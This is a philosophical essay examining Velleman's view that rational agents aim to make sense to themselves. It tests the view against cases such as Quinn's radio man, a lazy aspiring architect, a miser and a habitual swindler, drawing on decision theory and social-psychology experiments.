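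### Radios, mud and grass

Philosophers had already discussed two similar people. Anscombe imagines you telling someone that you want a saucer of mud, and that you don't want it for anything, you just want it. She thinks he would then try to find out what is desirable about it, such as whether the mud is a symbol, is delightful in some way, or gives you something to call your own. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, describes a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. He is clever, and supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems for a fee.

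The grass counter is the easiest of these people to understand. He can explain why he spends his days in the park, because he knows that he enjoys counting grass and nothing else. He can also say what is desirable about it, since Anscombe accepts "it's fun" as an answer. Rawls thinks we would first look for some other explanation, such as a neurotic wish to avoid people, but he accepts that if the man really enjoys only this, counting grass is what is good for him. The man meets the demand for evaluative intelligibility even though we may feel that he is wasting his talents, because that complaint is about what he enjoys.

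The person who wants mud doesn't meet this requirement as long as he refuses to say anything more. It is less clear whether he can explain himself. He does give a motive when he says "I just want it", but if the desire first appeared this morning for no apparent reason, it may puzzle him as much as kneeling in front of the car puzzled Dave. If he has wanted saucers of mud since childhood, he can at least recognise this as another instance of that desire.

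Quinn designed the example so that the radio man has nothing to say in favour of turning on radios. But after thirty years, he knows that he does it. If you found him with his hand on the dial and asked what he was doing, he could truthfully say that the radio was off and that he always turns them on, and this would explain what you saw.

We usually miss that these tests are separate, because one remark will often pass both. A woman who says she turns on the radio because she loves the song tells us both what moves her and what she likes about having the radio on. Quinn's man can tell us only what moves him. Quinn allows that the man's strange state may help to explain, causally, why he turns on a particular radio, but adds that it "does not make the act sensible". Velleman, however, uses "making sense" to mean explanation, so the radio man can apparently make sense in Velleman's way without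 doing anything sensible in Quinn's.

### Is a known disposition enough?

One might object that the reason the radio man gives is too thin to count as an explanation. "I turn on radios because I'm disposed to turn on radios" sounds much like the answer of Molière's medical degree candidate, who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

The radio man's answer explains a little. It rules out that he wanted the weather forecast or knocked the switch by accident, and he can predict from it what he is likely to do in the next room. Some of Velleman's own examples don't explain much more. "I'm punctual" explains an early arrival by little more than a habit of not being late. If that is good enough, the radio man's answer should be too, although he would understand himself better if he could connect the habit with his other motives.

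Smithies and Weiss point out that the man can't discover his disposition by reflection alone and has to infer it from watching what he does. So when he turned on his first radio, he was probably as baffled as Dave, and Velleman might not have counted the movement as a full-blooded action. After a few hundred radios, he expects to turn on the next one and knows why, and this understanding can reinforce the disposition. The disposition was already moving him, as Velleman requires, and he doesn't have to like it.

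It seems to follow from Velleman's theory that the radio man has a reason to turn on radios. Quinn thought he had none, and Smithies and Weiss defend this verdict by imagining the man thinking it over. He doesn't feel like listening, he doesn't enjoy turning radios on, and it doesn't benefit anyone. The mere fact that he keeps doing it doesn't count in its favour. They add the principle that someone has a reason to do something only if it would be rational for him to believe, on reflection, that he has one. (They mean reasons in the subjective sense, which concern what it is rational to do given one's limited information.) They conclude that the radio man has no reason, since he couldn't rationally believe that he has one.

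Velleman could accept the principle and say that the man is looking for the wrong thing. If reasons are considerations that would make an action explicable, the man should look for an explanation, and he has one. Velleman could add that most people in this condition would have strong reasons to stop, because turning on radios would keep interfering with their other motives, such as wanting to get to work on time. But the man we have imagined arranged his work around the radios, so Velleman's theory gives him a reason to turn them on that few of us would recognise as one. This is evidence against the theory as an account of reasons, but it doesn't show that the man fails to make sense to himself.

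Smithies and Weiss think he has no reason to turn radios on because he doesn't feel attracted to doing it. In their view, our desires give us reasons only because they dispose us to have such feelings. They call him a partial "affective zombie", since something moves him as a desire would, but without the feelings. Their requirement differs from Anscombe's because they don't insist that feeling attracted to something involves seeing it as good. Someone who felt drawn to turning radios on, with no idea what was good about it, could have a reason on their view and still fail her test.

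Neither requirement rules out the end itself. Someone who felt a small thrill every time a radio came on would satisfy both, and he might pursue the same end as Quinn's man, for its own sake and for just as many years. Quinn's example is strange because of the way the man has this end.

### Drinking coffee for the love of Sophocles

Suppose the radio man tells us that he thinks turning on radios is good. If he lacked evaluative intelligibility, this should help us understand him, but if Setiya is right, it wouldn't. Joseph Raz had written that he couldn't choose to have coffee for the reason that he loves Sophocles, meaning that we can choose only for what we take to be good reasons. Setiya replies by imagining a woman who does drink coffee because she loves Sophocles. Someone protests that this makes no sense, and learning that she thinks it is a reason to drink coffee presumably doesn't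 help him understand her.

Boswell answers, as he did about Dave, that the agent needs a specific good in mind. If the woman thinks drinking coffee *honours* Sophocles, we may wonder where she got the idea, but we can understand wanting to honour a writer.

He argues for this by comparing action with belief. If you ask someone why he believes it will rain, he can't just answer that it's true. Beliefs are supposed to be true, so he has only told you that this one is as it should be, without giving any evidence, such as the clouds. Similarly, if acting for a reason aims at justification, someone who says "I ought to" claims only that his action meets that aim. He must also have in mind some particular way in which the action is justified.

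Derek Baker has raised a version of Setiya's objection in which a woman has a blind urge to turn a knob counterclockwise. She also gets a feeling that there is a reason to turn it, although she knows the feeling is inaccurate. Baker says the feeling makes turning the knob no more intelligible. Boswell changes the example so that she desperately feels that turning the knob will free her from a dungeon, though she knows the door is locked. Now we can see the point of turning it, even if she has no hope of escaping.

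A harder objection is that the bare conviction that coffee honours Sophocles seems no less puzzling than the one that you ought to drink it. Boswell answers that the woman just has an odd theory about honour. We would stop being puzzled if we learned that she came to it through familiar psychological mechanisms. But he thinks no such history would help with someone who puts a book on his roof to have seventeen green books there, because seventeen seems like the number he ought to have.

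That contrast isn't so convincing. If we learned that the man grew up at number seventeen, in a house with a green door, and hasn't been happy anywhere since, we would understand much more about the books. Boswell would reply that this still can't be *his* reason for putting them there. Boswell would be right if a reason had to mention some good, but Velleman denies that it does.

Boswell also considers a miser who judges, whenever the subject comes up, that it would be charitable to give his employees bonuses. The idea doesn't move him, and handing out the money makes no sense to him, although he can name a specific good it would serve. Boswell says that the miser only assents to a proposition about charity and doesn't really feel or recognise its value. This is plausible, but it brings Boswell nearer to Velleman. Both would now say that an action isn't intelligible to someone who isn't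 moved by what is attractive about it. They still disagree about the radio man, because he is moved to turn on radios but sees no value in doing so.

Setiya goes further than Velleman here. As Kirwin explains his view, someone acts intentionally if he can truly say "I am doing this because *p*", where *p* explains what he does but needn't support it. "I'm turning it on because it's off" would be enough. Kirwin warns against inferring this view from the fact that people act for bad reasons, though she doesn't think Setiya does so. That fact doesn't show that someone can act while acknowledging that nothing supports what he is doing, just as the fact that people have false beliefs doesn't show that someone can believe a thing while acknowledging that it is false. The radio man would show that action differs from belief in this respect, provided that there could be such a man and that he really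 acts for a reason.

Even if Boswell is right about all this, the radio man can easily satisfy him. Suppose he comes to believe that every playing radio honours Marconi, who pioneered radio. He can now name a specific kind of good, and Boswell permits his odd theory about honour. He would still spend his days turning on radios. If he also still turned them on for their own sake, and regarded honouring Marconi as what was good about doing so, his final end would be the same as before.

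### Can consistency exclude him?

Someone might hope that a more formal standard would do better, by requiring the agent's preferences to fit together. In "The Story of Rational Action", Velleman argues that the axioms of decision theory are norms because they guarantee the agent a unified description of his preferences.

The guarantee comes from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. In the usual modern version there are four axioms:

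- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if he prefers L to M and M to N, he prefers L to N.
- Continuity: if he prefers L to M and M to N, some gamble between L and N is exactly as good to him as M.
- Independence: if he prefers L to M, he also prefers a gamble that yields L with probability *p*, and otherwise N, to one that yields M with probability *p*, and otherwise N.

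The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Buchak's *Decision Theory* explains that someone whose preferences satisfy the axioms has a utility function *u* such that he weakly prefers one lottery to another if and only if its expected utility is at least as high. The function is unique except that we may multiply it by a positive number and add a constant. It describes a person very compactly, since he may have preferences about endless gambles he has never considered. Somebody who wants to understand himself would understandably like to have one.

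Let the radio man's utility be the number of radios playing, so that *u*(*n*) = *n*, and give him three options.

| Option | Result | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 radios play for certain | 3 |
| B | 8 radios play if a fair coin lands heads, none if tails | ½ × 8 + ½ × 0 = 4 |
| C | 2 radios play for certain | 2 |

He prefers B to A and A to C. Transitivity requires him to prefer B to C, and he does, because 4 is more than 2. Since he ranks everything by a single number, his preferences could never form a cycle.

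To test independence, suppose we toss a second coin. If it lands heads, he gets the option he chose, and if it lands tails, ten radios play regardless of his choice. Choosing B is now worth ½ × 4 + ½ × 10 = 7, and choosing A is worth ½ × 3 + ½ × 10 = 6.5. He still prefers B, because the ten radios add 5 to both. In general, mixing in a third lottery N adds the same amount to both options, so the difference between B and A becomes *p* times the original, where *p* is the chance that he gets the option he chose. The other axioms hold too. He can compare any two lotteries, and an even chance of B or C is worth 3 to him, the same as A.

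Now take a kind woman called Ruth, who has a free evening. She would rather visit a lonely neighbour than cook at a shelter, because the neighbour has nobody else. She would rather cook than help a boy to revise, because hunger is more urgent than an exam. But she would rather help the boy than visit the neighbour, because the exam is tomorrow and the neighbour will still be there next week. A utility function for Ruth would have to satisfy

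*u*(visit) > *u*(cook) > *u*(revise) > *u*(visit),

so visiting would need a higher number than itself. She therefore has no utility function, and she could also lose money this way. If she planned to help the boy, and would pay £1 for any change of plan that she preferred, she could pay to cook instead, then to visit the neighbour, and then to help the boy after all. She would be £3 poorer with the plan she started with.

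This is a violation only if Ruth holds all three preferences at once. If she changed her mind between comparisons, she would be indecisive but not inconsistent. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* suggests that we find such a cycle inconsistent because we tend to think her first two preferences "imply" that she prefers visiting to helping the boy, which would contradict the third.

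So the radio man satisfies the axioms and Ruth doesn't. The arithmetic doesn't depend on what he counts, so it would be the same if *n* were the number of people he had insulted or rescued. It would also be the same for a machine with a single goal. Ruth can become consistent by reversing any one of her preferences. The axioms don't determine which one, and she can be just as kind afterwards.

Consistency doesn't select ends, then, and decision theorists don't generally expect it to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* notes that by "desirability" they mean desirability according to the agent. Anscombe was asking for something else. Rawls likewise says that the more evident principles of rational choice leave a great deal undecided. He sees no sure way to rule out as irrational even a majority's hatred of religious or sexual practices that do no social injury, and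 he relies on independent principles of justice to limit what people may do about such feelings.

### What the utility function leaves out

For Velleman, making sense involves more than consistency. Imagine two more people who rank lotteries by the expected number of radios playing, one because he loves the din and the other because he gets a pound for each radio and values every pound equally. The same utility function describes their preferences and those of Quinn's man, but the three would explain themselves differently. If the payments stopped, it would no longer make sense for the paid man to go on, while the others would have no new reason to stop.

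The agent may also have a utility function without knowing it. Buchak mentions this as a strength of the theorem, since we can work out the function from someone's preferences even if it is "opaque to her". The axioms ensure that a unified description of the agent's preferences exists, but for Velleman's purposes the agent still has to find it. The radio man could have satisfied all four axioms on his first day, when he had no idea what he was doing.

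Philosophers also disagree about whether the function describes anything in the agent's mind. Buchak distinguishes formalists, who say utility doesn't refer to anything real, from psychological realists, who say it does and may identify it with something like strength of desire. If the formalists are right, "I maximise *u*" is a convenient record of a person's preferences, and it is hard to see how it could explain them. Velleman's argument seems better suited to psychological realism, because on that view someone who learned his utility function would learn how strongly he wanted various things.

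Ruth can explain each of her preferences by saying that she is soft-hearted and tends to favour whichever person she has just been comparing with somebody else, but she can't say what she wants from the evening as a whole. Velleman would presumably regard this as a flaw in her self-understanding and a reason to revise her preferences, though some of what she does could still make sense.

Ruth's difficulty comes partly from caring about three people. The radio man never has to explain why he sacrificed one thing he cares about for another. Ruth could make her life easier to describe by no longer caring about the neighbour and the shelter, and the axioms wouldn't count against that. Velleman's fuller standard might, because she thinks of herself as someone who cares about both and would find it hard to explain why she stopped.

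## The lazy person with ambitions: change your conduct or your self-image?

Ruth could have made her evening simpler by caring about fewer people. Someone whose laziness gets in the way of her ambitions has a similar choice. In *How We Get Along*, Velleman expects such a person to feel pressure to overcome her laziness, because it is hard to make sense of conduct that repeatedly keeps you from getting what you want.

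Suppose Nina wants to be an architect. Every September for six years she has enrolled on an evening course, but she has spent most evenings lying on the sofa watching television. She can partly explain this, because she knows she is lazy, but her ambition makes it harder to explain. If she went to class this evening instead, her laziness would make that harder to explain too.

Nina could end the conflict by overcoming her laziness, but she could also end it by giving up architecture, since a person with an easy job who likes television isn't puzzling. Rees (2014), in *Are intelligible agents square?*, points out that Velleman has to assume either that a lazy person with ambitions can't abandon them or that she would make less sense to herself if she did. Rees doubts that overcoming a vice you admit to will always make more sense than the alternatives.

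Nina could even leave her conduct as it is and decide that she is a dreamer who enjoys planning a career more than she would enjoy having one. That would explain both her enrolments and her time on the sofa, and it may well be the most accurate description of her.

We can't choose between these solutions by asking which change she could explain. Ambitious people sometimes force themselves off the sofa, and lazy people give up ambitions that turn out to be hard work, so either trait could explain her getting rid of the other.

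In *Meaning*, Velleman (2015) contrasts explaining an action causally, by motives and traits, with seeing how it furthers the arc of a drama. A woman who conquers her laziness and builds a library may have a more satisfying story than one who cancels her enrolment, but Velleman's standard for rational agents is causal explanation. Rees suspects that the two kinds of understanding are less independent than he thinks. Even if she is right, people can ruin themselves in satisfying stories, as Macbeth does.

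Marcel Lieberman would say that we have left out what Nina thinks is worth doing. He argues that commitments, especially in their role in self-understanding, require beliefs about what is really valuable. *Self-conception and substantive commitments* (2009) treats Velleman's theory as the strongest challenge to this position. If Lieberman is right, Nina could lose her commitment by ceasing to believe in the value of architecture. But she could also drop the commitment and keep the belief, just as most of us think medicine is worthwhile without wanting to be doctors.

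### Pretending to be a non-smoker

Whether anything else favours reform depends on how people change to fit a new self-conception. Velleman, in *Practical Reflection*, starts from someone looking at their face in a mirror, who is both trying to see it and presenting it to be seen. Velleman (2020), in *Self to Self*, compares a self-image to a photograph with "This is me" written on the back. Unlike a photograph, a self-image can change the person it depicts. Thinking of yourself as shy, or as interested in jazz, can help make you so.

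Velleman often explains this with an analogy from the theatre. In *Reflecting* (2009), he describes an improvising actor who plays himself and is also his own audience. As the actor, he does what the audience is ready to understand, and as the audience, he can rely on the actor to do so.

In *Motivation by Ideal*, Velleman (2002) gives an example from his years of practising Tae Kwon Do. Beginners bow to the instructor and call everyone "Sir" or "Ma'am" from their first class. They can't yet belong to the tradition they are acting out, but most of them soon come to mean these gestures.

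The same essay describes a colleague who wanted to stop smoking. He knew that smoking was bad for him in the long run, but the next cigarette always seemed worth having, since he could just as well quit after it. He finally stopped by no longer thinking of himself as a smoker. Velleman suggests that he was playing a game of make-believe, in which he had no craving and didn't like the taste. If he had still seen himself as a smoker refusing a cigarette, he would have had to face withdrawal, and would probably have given in. Seeing himself as a non-smoker, he was just carrying on as usual when he didn't light up, and if his hands shook, he could try to ignore it as an odd irritation.

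Velleman admits that the pretence was partly irrational, because the man ignored real cravings. But it turned him into a non-smoker, which Velleman calls "a more rational sort of person to be". His reasons for smoking had conflicted with all his other reasons, so once he no longer had reasons to smoke, he had to sacrifice less to do what he had most reason to do.

Nina could try the same trick and imagine that she is hard-working. More importantly, the smoker's case suggests that she could choose between her options by getting rid of whichever motive conflicts with most of the others. Laziness interferes with nearly everything, including seeing friends and paying bills on time, while an ambition to be an architect mostly interferes with having free evenings. So for many lazy people, changing their conduct is probably the better way to make sense of themselves.

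But this depends on what else the person wants. If Nina is happy with every other part of her quiet life, her ambition doesn't fit, and she would be less conflicted without it. The same reasoning applies whatever the ambition is for. If she wanted to run a protection racket but were too lazy to collect the money, it could support working harder.

One might also doubt that changing yourself is a way of knowing yourself. *Practical Reflection* (1992), a review with the same title as Velleman's first book, grants that people often act to fulfil their self-concepts, but denies that they gain knowledge by doing so. According to the reviewer, someone who tells a waiter "I'll have the salad" first decides on the salad and only then predicts that he will have it, whereas knowledge has to conform to facts that are already there. On this view, Nina could satisfy a wish for self-knowledge by admitting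 that she is lazy.

According to the reviewer, Velleman holds that you may say whatever you like about what you will have for lunch, because you will have whatever you say. This may show that the diner is entitled to his prediction, but it gives him no basis for choosing what to order. Similarly, if Nina could make either "I'm going to be an architect" or "I've given that up" true by believing it, she would be entitled to believe either.

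### Would a miser make more sense if he reformed?

Rees's main arguments target the theory as a whole. She disputes both the claim that making sense to oneself and others is a constitutive aim of action and the claim that this aim is the source of norms.

Against the first claim, she argues that an agent can deliberately do something that makes sense in terms of neither her self-conception nor other people's conceptions of her. For example, a shy accountant might climb on a table at a wedding and sing, knowing that this is utterly unlike him and that his family will be astonished.

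Velleman could reply that the accountant must have had some motive, such as boredom with being shy. A self-conception includes beliefs about one's motives as well as one's traits, so if he knows he is bored, he can explain the singing. This reply is reasonable, but if any motive that someone knowingly acts on is enough to make the action intelligible, then deliberate actions could hardly fail to be intelligible, and saying that we aim at intelligibility would mean very little.

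Velleman could instead admit some exceptions. Rees notes that Velleman had put his view more weakly in *Motivation by Ideal*, which says that the action we take is "usually" the one whose story we have in mind. That claim allows for the accountant's occasional song on a table. But a constitutive aim has to be present in every instance of the activity, so Velleman would have to say that the accountant wasn't fully acting, even though he climbed onto the table deliberately.

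Against the second claim, Rees argues that people with some vices wouldn't make more sense to themselves or to others if they reformed. Misers are a plausible example. When Ebenezer Scrooge turns up generous after Christmas in Dickens's story, his clerk briefly thinks of calling for a strait-waistcoat. Scrooge can at least explain the change to himself, because ghosts have visited him. A miser can ordinarily predict what he will do with his money, and so can everyone else. If he became generous without a experience like Scrooge's, he would probably be as puzzled as his clerk.

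Laziness is a convenient vice for Velleman to discuss, because it frustrates the lazy person's own plans. Avarice needn't frustrate the miser's plans, since he wants to keep his money and does keep it.

Rees adds that someone may make more sense by becoming *more* vicious. A landlord might cheat all his tenants except one old woman, whom he treats fairly without knowing why. He could remove the anomaly by treating everyone fairly or by cheating her as well. Cheating her would be a much smaller change, and "I cheat my tenants" would then describe him without exception. If we apply the lesson of the smoker's case, he should stop treating her fairly.

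The landlord might look into his motives and find that the woman reminds him of his grandmother. He could then make sense of himself as a cheat with a soft spot, and he would have no need to cheat her. But this would let him keep his one decent habit without giving him a reason to extend it to the other tenants.

Rees concludes that we should reject both claims. Her argument about vice is strong if Velleman's norms are supposed to push everyone towards virtue, whatever their character. It is weaker against the claim that making sense gives people reasons. Velleman could accept that the miser has a reason to stay a miser, as he apparently has to accept that the torturer has reasons to torture. For people whose vices suit them, the rational pressure against change that Hazlett finds in the theory is pressure against reform. Any general pressure towards morality probably comes from their dealings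 with other people.

### Bad spellers, tidy children and angry cyclists

All this assumes that people adjust themselves to their self-conceptions. Velleman reviews the evidence, which comes mostly from social psychology, in an essay from 2000, reprinted in *Self to Self*. He begins with Prescott Lecky's book *Self-Consistency* (1945). Lecky described an intelligent student who can't learn to spell, despite years of extra lessons, because he thinks of himself as a poor speller. Lecky thought that the same motive, a need to be consistent with his idea of himself, keeps the student from stealing. If this is right, knowing that she is lazy may be part of what keeps Nina on the sofa.

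Velleman thinks Lecky exaggerated, but some experiments with children support Lecky. In a 1975 study by Miller, Brickman and Bolen, adults repeatedly told some schoolchildren that they *were* tidy and others that they *ought* to be. The first group littered much less, and the change lasted. The second group improved a little, then went back to littering as much as children who had been told nothing about tidiness.

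In 1980, Grusec and Redler got children who had won marbles in a game to give some of them to poor children. They praised some of the children for this, and told others that it showed they liked to help people. Among eight-year-olds, both remarks led the children to give away more marbles later, but only those told they liked to help also gave away more of their coloured pencils. Neither remark had any effect on five- and six-year-olds, who may have been too young to understand lasting traits.

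But "tidy" and "helpful" are compliments, so the children may have wanted to deserve them rather than to make sense of themselves. To separate these motives, psychologists needed to see whether people would also conform to descriptions they disliked.

Aronson and Carlsmith tested this in 1962. They asked people to pick out schizophrenics from photographs, which came at random from a Harvard yearbook, and gave them made-up scores. Some people's scores showed them failing repeatedly and then doing well on the last set. When allowed to redo that set, they changed more of their answers than people whose scores had been poor throughout, as if they preferred to go on failing. Other researchers have replicated this result only some of the time, most persuasively with people who already had a low opinion of themselves and were fairly certain of it. Velleman himself says that this research doesn't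 clearly demonstrate the motive. So the evidence that people stay lazy because they think they are lazy is rather weak.

Emotions provide better evidence. Zillman, Johnson and Day had someone anger their subjects, then had the subjects exercise vigorously. Those who could retaliate some time after exercising did so more harshly than those who could retaliate straight away. The researchers thought that the exercise still had people worked up, but that after a while they mistook this for anger. They then behaved as angrily as they thought they were. A wish to look good wouldn't explain this, since few people are proud of being angry.

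The most famous experiment, Festinger and Carlsmith's from 1959, has fared worse. They gave people a boring task and paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next person that it was enjoyable. The people who got $1 came to believe what they had said. Velleman's explanation is that the people who got $20 saw the money as a good enough reason for saying it, while those who got $1 didn't and so made sense of their behaviour by deciding that they had enjoyed the task. He wrote in 2000 that researchers had replicated the effect hundreds if not thousands of times, and in 2014 he called people's drive to fit their self-conceptions perhaps social psychology's "most robust finding".

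That now looks too confident. In 2024, David Vaidis, Willem Sleegers and colleagues published *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, in which 39 laboratories tested a later version of the experiment on 4,898 people. Some participants freely chose to write an essay against their own views, others had little choice about writing one, and a third group wrote about something neutral. If Velleman is right, the people who chose freely should have changed their minds more than those with little choice, because they couldn't explain the essay by saying that they had to write it. The researchers found no significant difference between the first two groups. People who freely argued against their own views ended up with different attitudes from those who wrote about something neutral, but they may have found their own arguments persuasive.

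This replication weakens what many psychologists considered the best evidence for the motive. But it didn't repeat the experiments on tidiness, helpfulness or anger, and it doesn't show that self-conceptions have no effect on what people do.

Even if all the experiments had held up, they wouldn't show that the motive favours good conduct. In a 1986 study, Wegner, Vallacher and colleagues had students do a clerical task and then suggested descriptions of what they had been doing. Students who came to see the task as helping the experimenter became keener on future chances to help, while those who saw it as earning extra credit became keener on future chances to get ahead. Velleman also borrows an example from the psychologist Joseph Nuttin, about a boy who wants to lie to his parents so he can go on holiday with his friends. Velleman says the boy's practical reason condones the lie if he can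 fit it into his idea of himself.

Velleman himself says that a moral philosophy based on Lecky's idea still needs to explain why it is more rational to think of yourself as honest than as dishonest, or as a good speller than as a bad one. He refers readers to *Practical Reflection* for his own attempt.

### Descriptions that don't come true

Velleman does put a limit on which self-conceptions people can adopt. A man in his office says to himself, "I'm leaving." Sometimes saying so adds enough to his motives that he leaves. At other times his motives for leaving are still too weak, and he stays at his desk. Velleman counts this as weakness of will. It happens because our descriptions of ourselves come true so often that we don't notice when we are describing someone we can't be.

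In *Velleman on the Work of Human Agency*, Schapiro (2014) imagines sitting down to grade a stack of papers and finding, an hour later, that she has only answered emails and shopped online. She thinks it would be natural to say, "I don't know what I've been doing!" (Nina must have said something similar many times.) Velleman replied that Schapiro's example was exactly what he had in mind.

On this theory, wishful thinking is acceptable only if it will come true. Schapiro wonders why we should call even the successful wishful thinker authentic, since the thinker might be giving up some authenticity now to gain more later. The theory is also hard to apply, because Nina will be pretending during her first week as a hard-working student and can't yet know whether she is becoming hard-working or will stay lazy.

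The limit does mean that people can't adopt any self-conception they like. In his Tae Kwon Do classes, Velleman noticed that some students had very little aggression. They imagined being under attack, like everyone else, but their threatening yells "always sound like peeps". Nina may likewise find that she doesn't have enough energy to play an architect. Or she may announce that she has given up architecture and then catch herself redesigning the dentist's waiting room. The limit could therefore settle her case either way, depending on what she is actually like.

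This limit doesn't stop someone whose motives already suit villainy. When the torturer describes himself as cruel, he doesn't have to pretend or wait for the description to become true. He would run into the limit if he decided that he was gentle, because he would keep lapsing into cruelty and would count as weak-willed for it.

The torturer may have more room to change than this suggests. Velleman borrows from Freud the idea that some of our drives have only a vague direction. He put his own aggression into kicking people who were wearing padded helmets, and other people put theirs into their careers. If the torturer's cruelty draws on a drive like this, he might be able to become a boxer, and so make that self-conception true too. But he would need a reason to prefer it. The smoker had plenty of reasons to become someone else, because smoking conflicted with everything else he wanted, while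 a torturer who is content with the rest of his life has no such conflict.

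## The deceiver: does wanting to be understood push people towards morality?

A torturer who is content with his life still has to live among other people, which Velleman thinks pushes us towards morality. The push should be especially strong against lying, since a liar makes himself harder to understand. We can therefore test the argument on a man who lies all the time.

Martin sells shares in a vineyard that doesn't exist. He has told his investors that frost ruined last year's harvest and his neighbours that he is a retired vet. He made enough money years ago and carries on because he loves fooling people. He knows that he is a liar who enjoys his work, and that description explains nearly everything he does.

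### From making sense to getting along

In *Interacting*, a chapter of *How We Get Along*, Velleman (2009) asks what difference it should make to me that you are a rational agent. Decision theorists would say I should choose my best move given what I expect you to do, knowing that you are doing the same. Kant would say I should respect you and never treat you merely as a means. Velleman answers that I should regard you as a "fellow self-enacting improviser", someone who is also trying to act in ways that make sense coming from him. To deal with you successfully, I have to understand your behaviour, and I can best do that in terms of your wants, plans, habits and so on.

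You also affect whether I can make sense of my own behaviour. In *Theory*, a later chapter, Velleman points out that I may need to understand your replies before I can respond intelligibly, and that I may not understand them unless I have already made myself understood. If I hold out my hand to someone who has never seen a handshake, I can't predict what he will do, so I won't know what to do next. People therefore settle on familiar ways of greeting each other, queueing or buying a round of drinks, which Velleman calls "shared scenarios". He compares a community to a troupe of actors who improvise variations on a theme.

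Nothing about this is moral so far, since people could share a scenario for duelling. But Velleman thinks that people who want to make sense will gradually change their scenarios. *Morality, Agency, and Other People* (Walden 2018) sets out the steps, which lead to what Velleman calls "universality, transparency, and mutuality".

The step to universality depends on simplicity. People can follow a way of life more easily if they share values, and if those values apply to recognisable kinds of case without needless exceptions. "We keep our promises" is easier to follow than the same rule with exceptions for particular days or people. Velleman therefore expects people to discourage private exceptions and to stop drawing unnecessary distinctions between persons.

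Transparency matters because people can act out a scenario together more easily when each understands what the others are doing. If someone I'm dealing with isn't doing what he seems to be doing, I will misread his next move, and he will have to allow for my mistake. So people have a reason to arrange their dealings so that they have fewer occasions to deceive each other.

Everyone in a scenario has an interest in its being comprehensible, and they can all acknowledge that this interest is mutual. Velleman thinks that people who recognise one another as rational agents should come to have a "complex interpersonal regard". He adds that improvising together helps people develop a mental process that works in many ways like a conscience.

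### Where Martin can stop

Martin can accept the first part of this argument. He couldn't sell shares without a settled practice of selling them, and he understands his investors very well. He makes himself an exception to the practice by taking money for something he hasn't got. But this doesn't make his conduct harder to explain, because "I fool people" describes his dealings with everyone. If he were honest with one investor, he would introduce an exception, like the landlord who cheats all his tenants but one.

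Transparency should give him more trouble. Suppose he told ten investors ten different stories. Any two of them might compare notes, so he would have 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 possible conversations to worry about. He could remove that worry by telling everyone the truth, but also by telling everyone the same lie. A wish for simplicity therefore gives him a strong reason to lie consistently, and only a weaker one to go further and be honest.

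Martin's lie would still put him in awkward situations. When a dog starts choking at a barbecue, everyone turns to Martin, the supposed retired vet, and he has to work out what a vet would do and how much of it he can fake. An honest man wouldn't have this problem. But Martin can explain to himself what he is doing even when the act is hard to keep up, just as an air traffic controller can easily say what she is doing and why, although her job is complicated.

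Velleman also demands that agents be authentic, and Martin meets this demand. As Hazlett explains, Velleman calls a person inauthentic when he acts on a false conception of what he is doing, and Martin knows exactly what he is doing. In *Reflecting*, Velleman describes a properly unified agent as someone who knowingly portrays himself, *for himself*. Martin fits this description because the part he plays for himself is that of a man who is fooling his neighbours by playing the vet.

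Velleman thinks that people come to believe what they say, so Martin might eventually come to believe his own act. But on Velleman's account of the 1959 experiment on lying for money, people don't need to believe a lie if they can already explain why they told it, as Martin can.

The step to mutuality depends on how people respond to recognising one another. Martin recognises his investors as agents trying to interpret him, because otherwise he couldn't mislead them. But this doesn't make him care about them, and he deals with them much as the decision theorists recommend. If he develops something like a conscience from improvising, it may only warn him when he is about to contradict himself.

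Martin's deception does deprive him of help in understanding himself. Hazlett quotes Velleman as saying that rational agency favours taking part in a shared way of life because of "the resources for self-understanding that it affords". We learn a good deal about ourselves from people who know us. A friend might notice that Martin always picks investors who resemble his father, but nobody who believes in the vineyard could tell him so. This is probably Velleman's best argument against him, because it concerns how well Martin understands himself rather than how convenient his life is.

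Martin could get much of this help, though, by confiding in one person. Suppose he takes on an accomplice, Vera. They are completely honest with each other, have their own routines for swindling people, and notice each other's habits. The wish to be understood has pushed Martin from lying alone into an honest partnership, but Vera is the only other person who has gained from it.

### Between Kant and Williams

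Velleman doesn't claim that his argument would stop someone like Martin. In a passage that Hazlett quotes, he says only that rational pressures "favor ways of life structured by universality, transparency, and mutuality". According to the publisher's description of the book, practical reasoning is "pro-moral" but doesn't require anyone to act morally. Velleman calls this position a "middle ground between Williams and Kant".

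Kant's own example of an immoral action resembles what Martin does. He imagined a man who borrows money and promises to repay it, knowing that he can't. Kant argued that the man couldn't will everyone to act this way, because nobody would then believe such promises, so his conduct is irrational whatever he wants. Williams would have asked whether Martin has any motive that honesty would serve, or could reach one by sound deliberation. If not, it would be false to tell Martin that he has a reason to stop, though we could still call him a crook.

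Velleman begins *Foundations*, another chapter of the book, with a passage in which Williams discusses Kant's idea of an objective demand, one that anyone must accept to be a rational agent. In the passage Velleman quotes, Williams finds this idea of objectivity perfectly adequate but denies that the basic demands of morality are objective in this sense. Like Kant, Velleman thinks there is something every agent must accept. He thinks it is the aim of making sense, and he agrees with Williams that this aim isn't yet morality.

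Morality arises only when people who have this aim live together. In the book's introduction, Velleman suggests that our ways of getting along are the topsoil over the bedrock of practical reason and human nature, and that morality could never take root without that topsoil. Practical reason therefore supports morality only "at one remove", and he accepts that this makes morality's foundations less secure than rationalists usually claim.

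Other philosophers with similar projects differ over how much they expect to derive. Christine Korsgaard, whose theory Katsafanas also describes, argues that only Kant's categorical imperative can fully unify an agent, and that every action is therefore subject to it. That would be a much stronger result than Velleman's. Sharon Street expects less, holding that anyone who values things is committed to making his values cohere, and that he can justify one of them only by appealing to others. If Martin's values already cohere, Street's standard gives us no further argument to offer him.

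We can call a standard weakly normative if it counts for or against some options without settling which ends an agent must have. Street's requirement of coherence and Velleman's aim of making sense are both weak in this sense. But "weak" and "favor" are still vague.

### What does "favor" mean?

It might mean that Martin has a reason to be honest, but other reasons can outweigh it. Velleman's text gives this reading some support. He says deception generally hinders our collaborations, and Hazlett takes him to be describing rational pressure on individuals. The choking dog seems to give Martin a small reason of this kind to stop pretending to be a vet.

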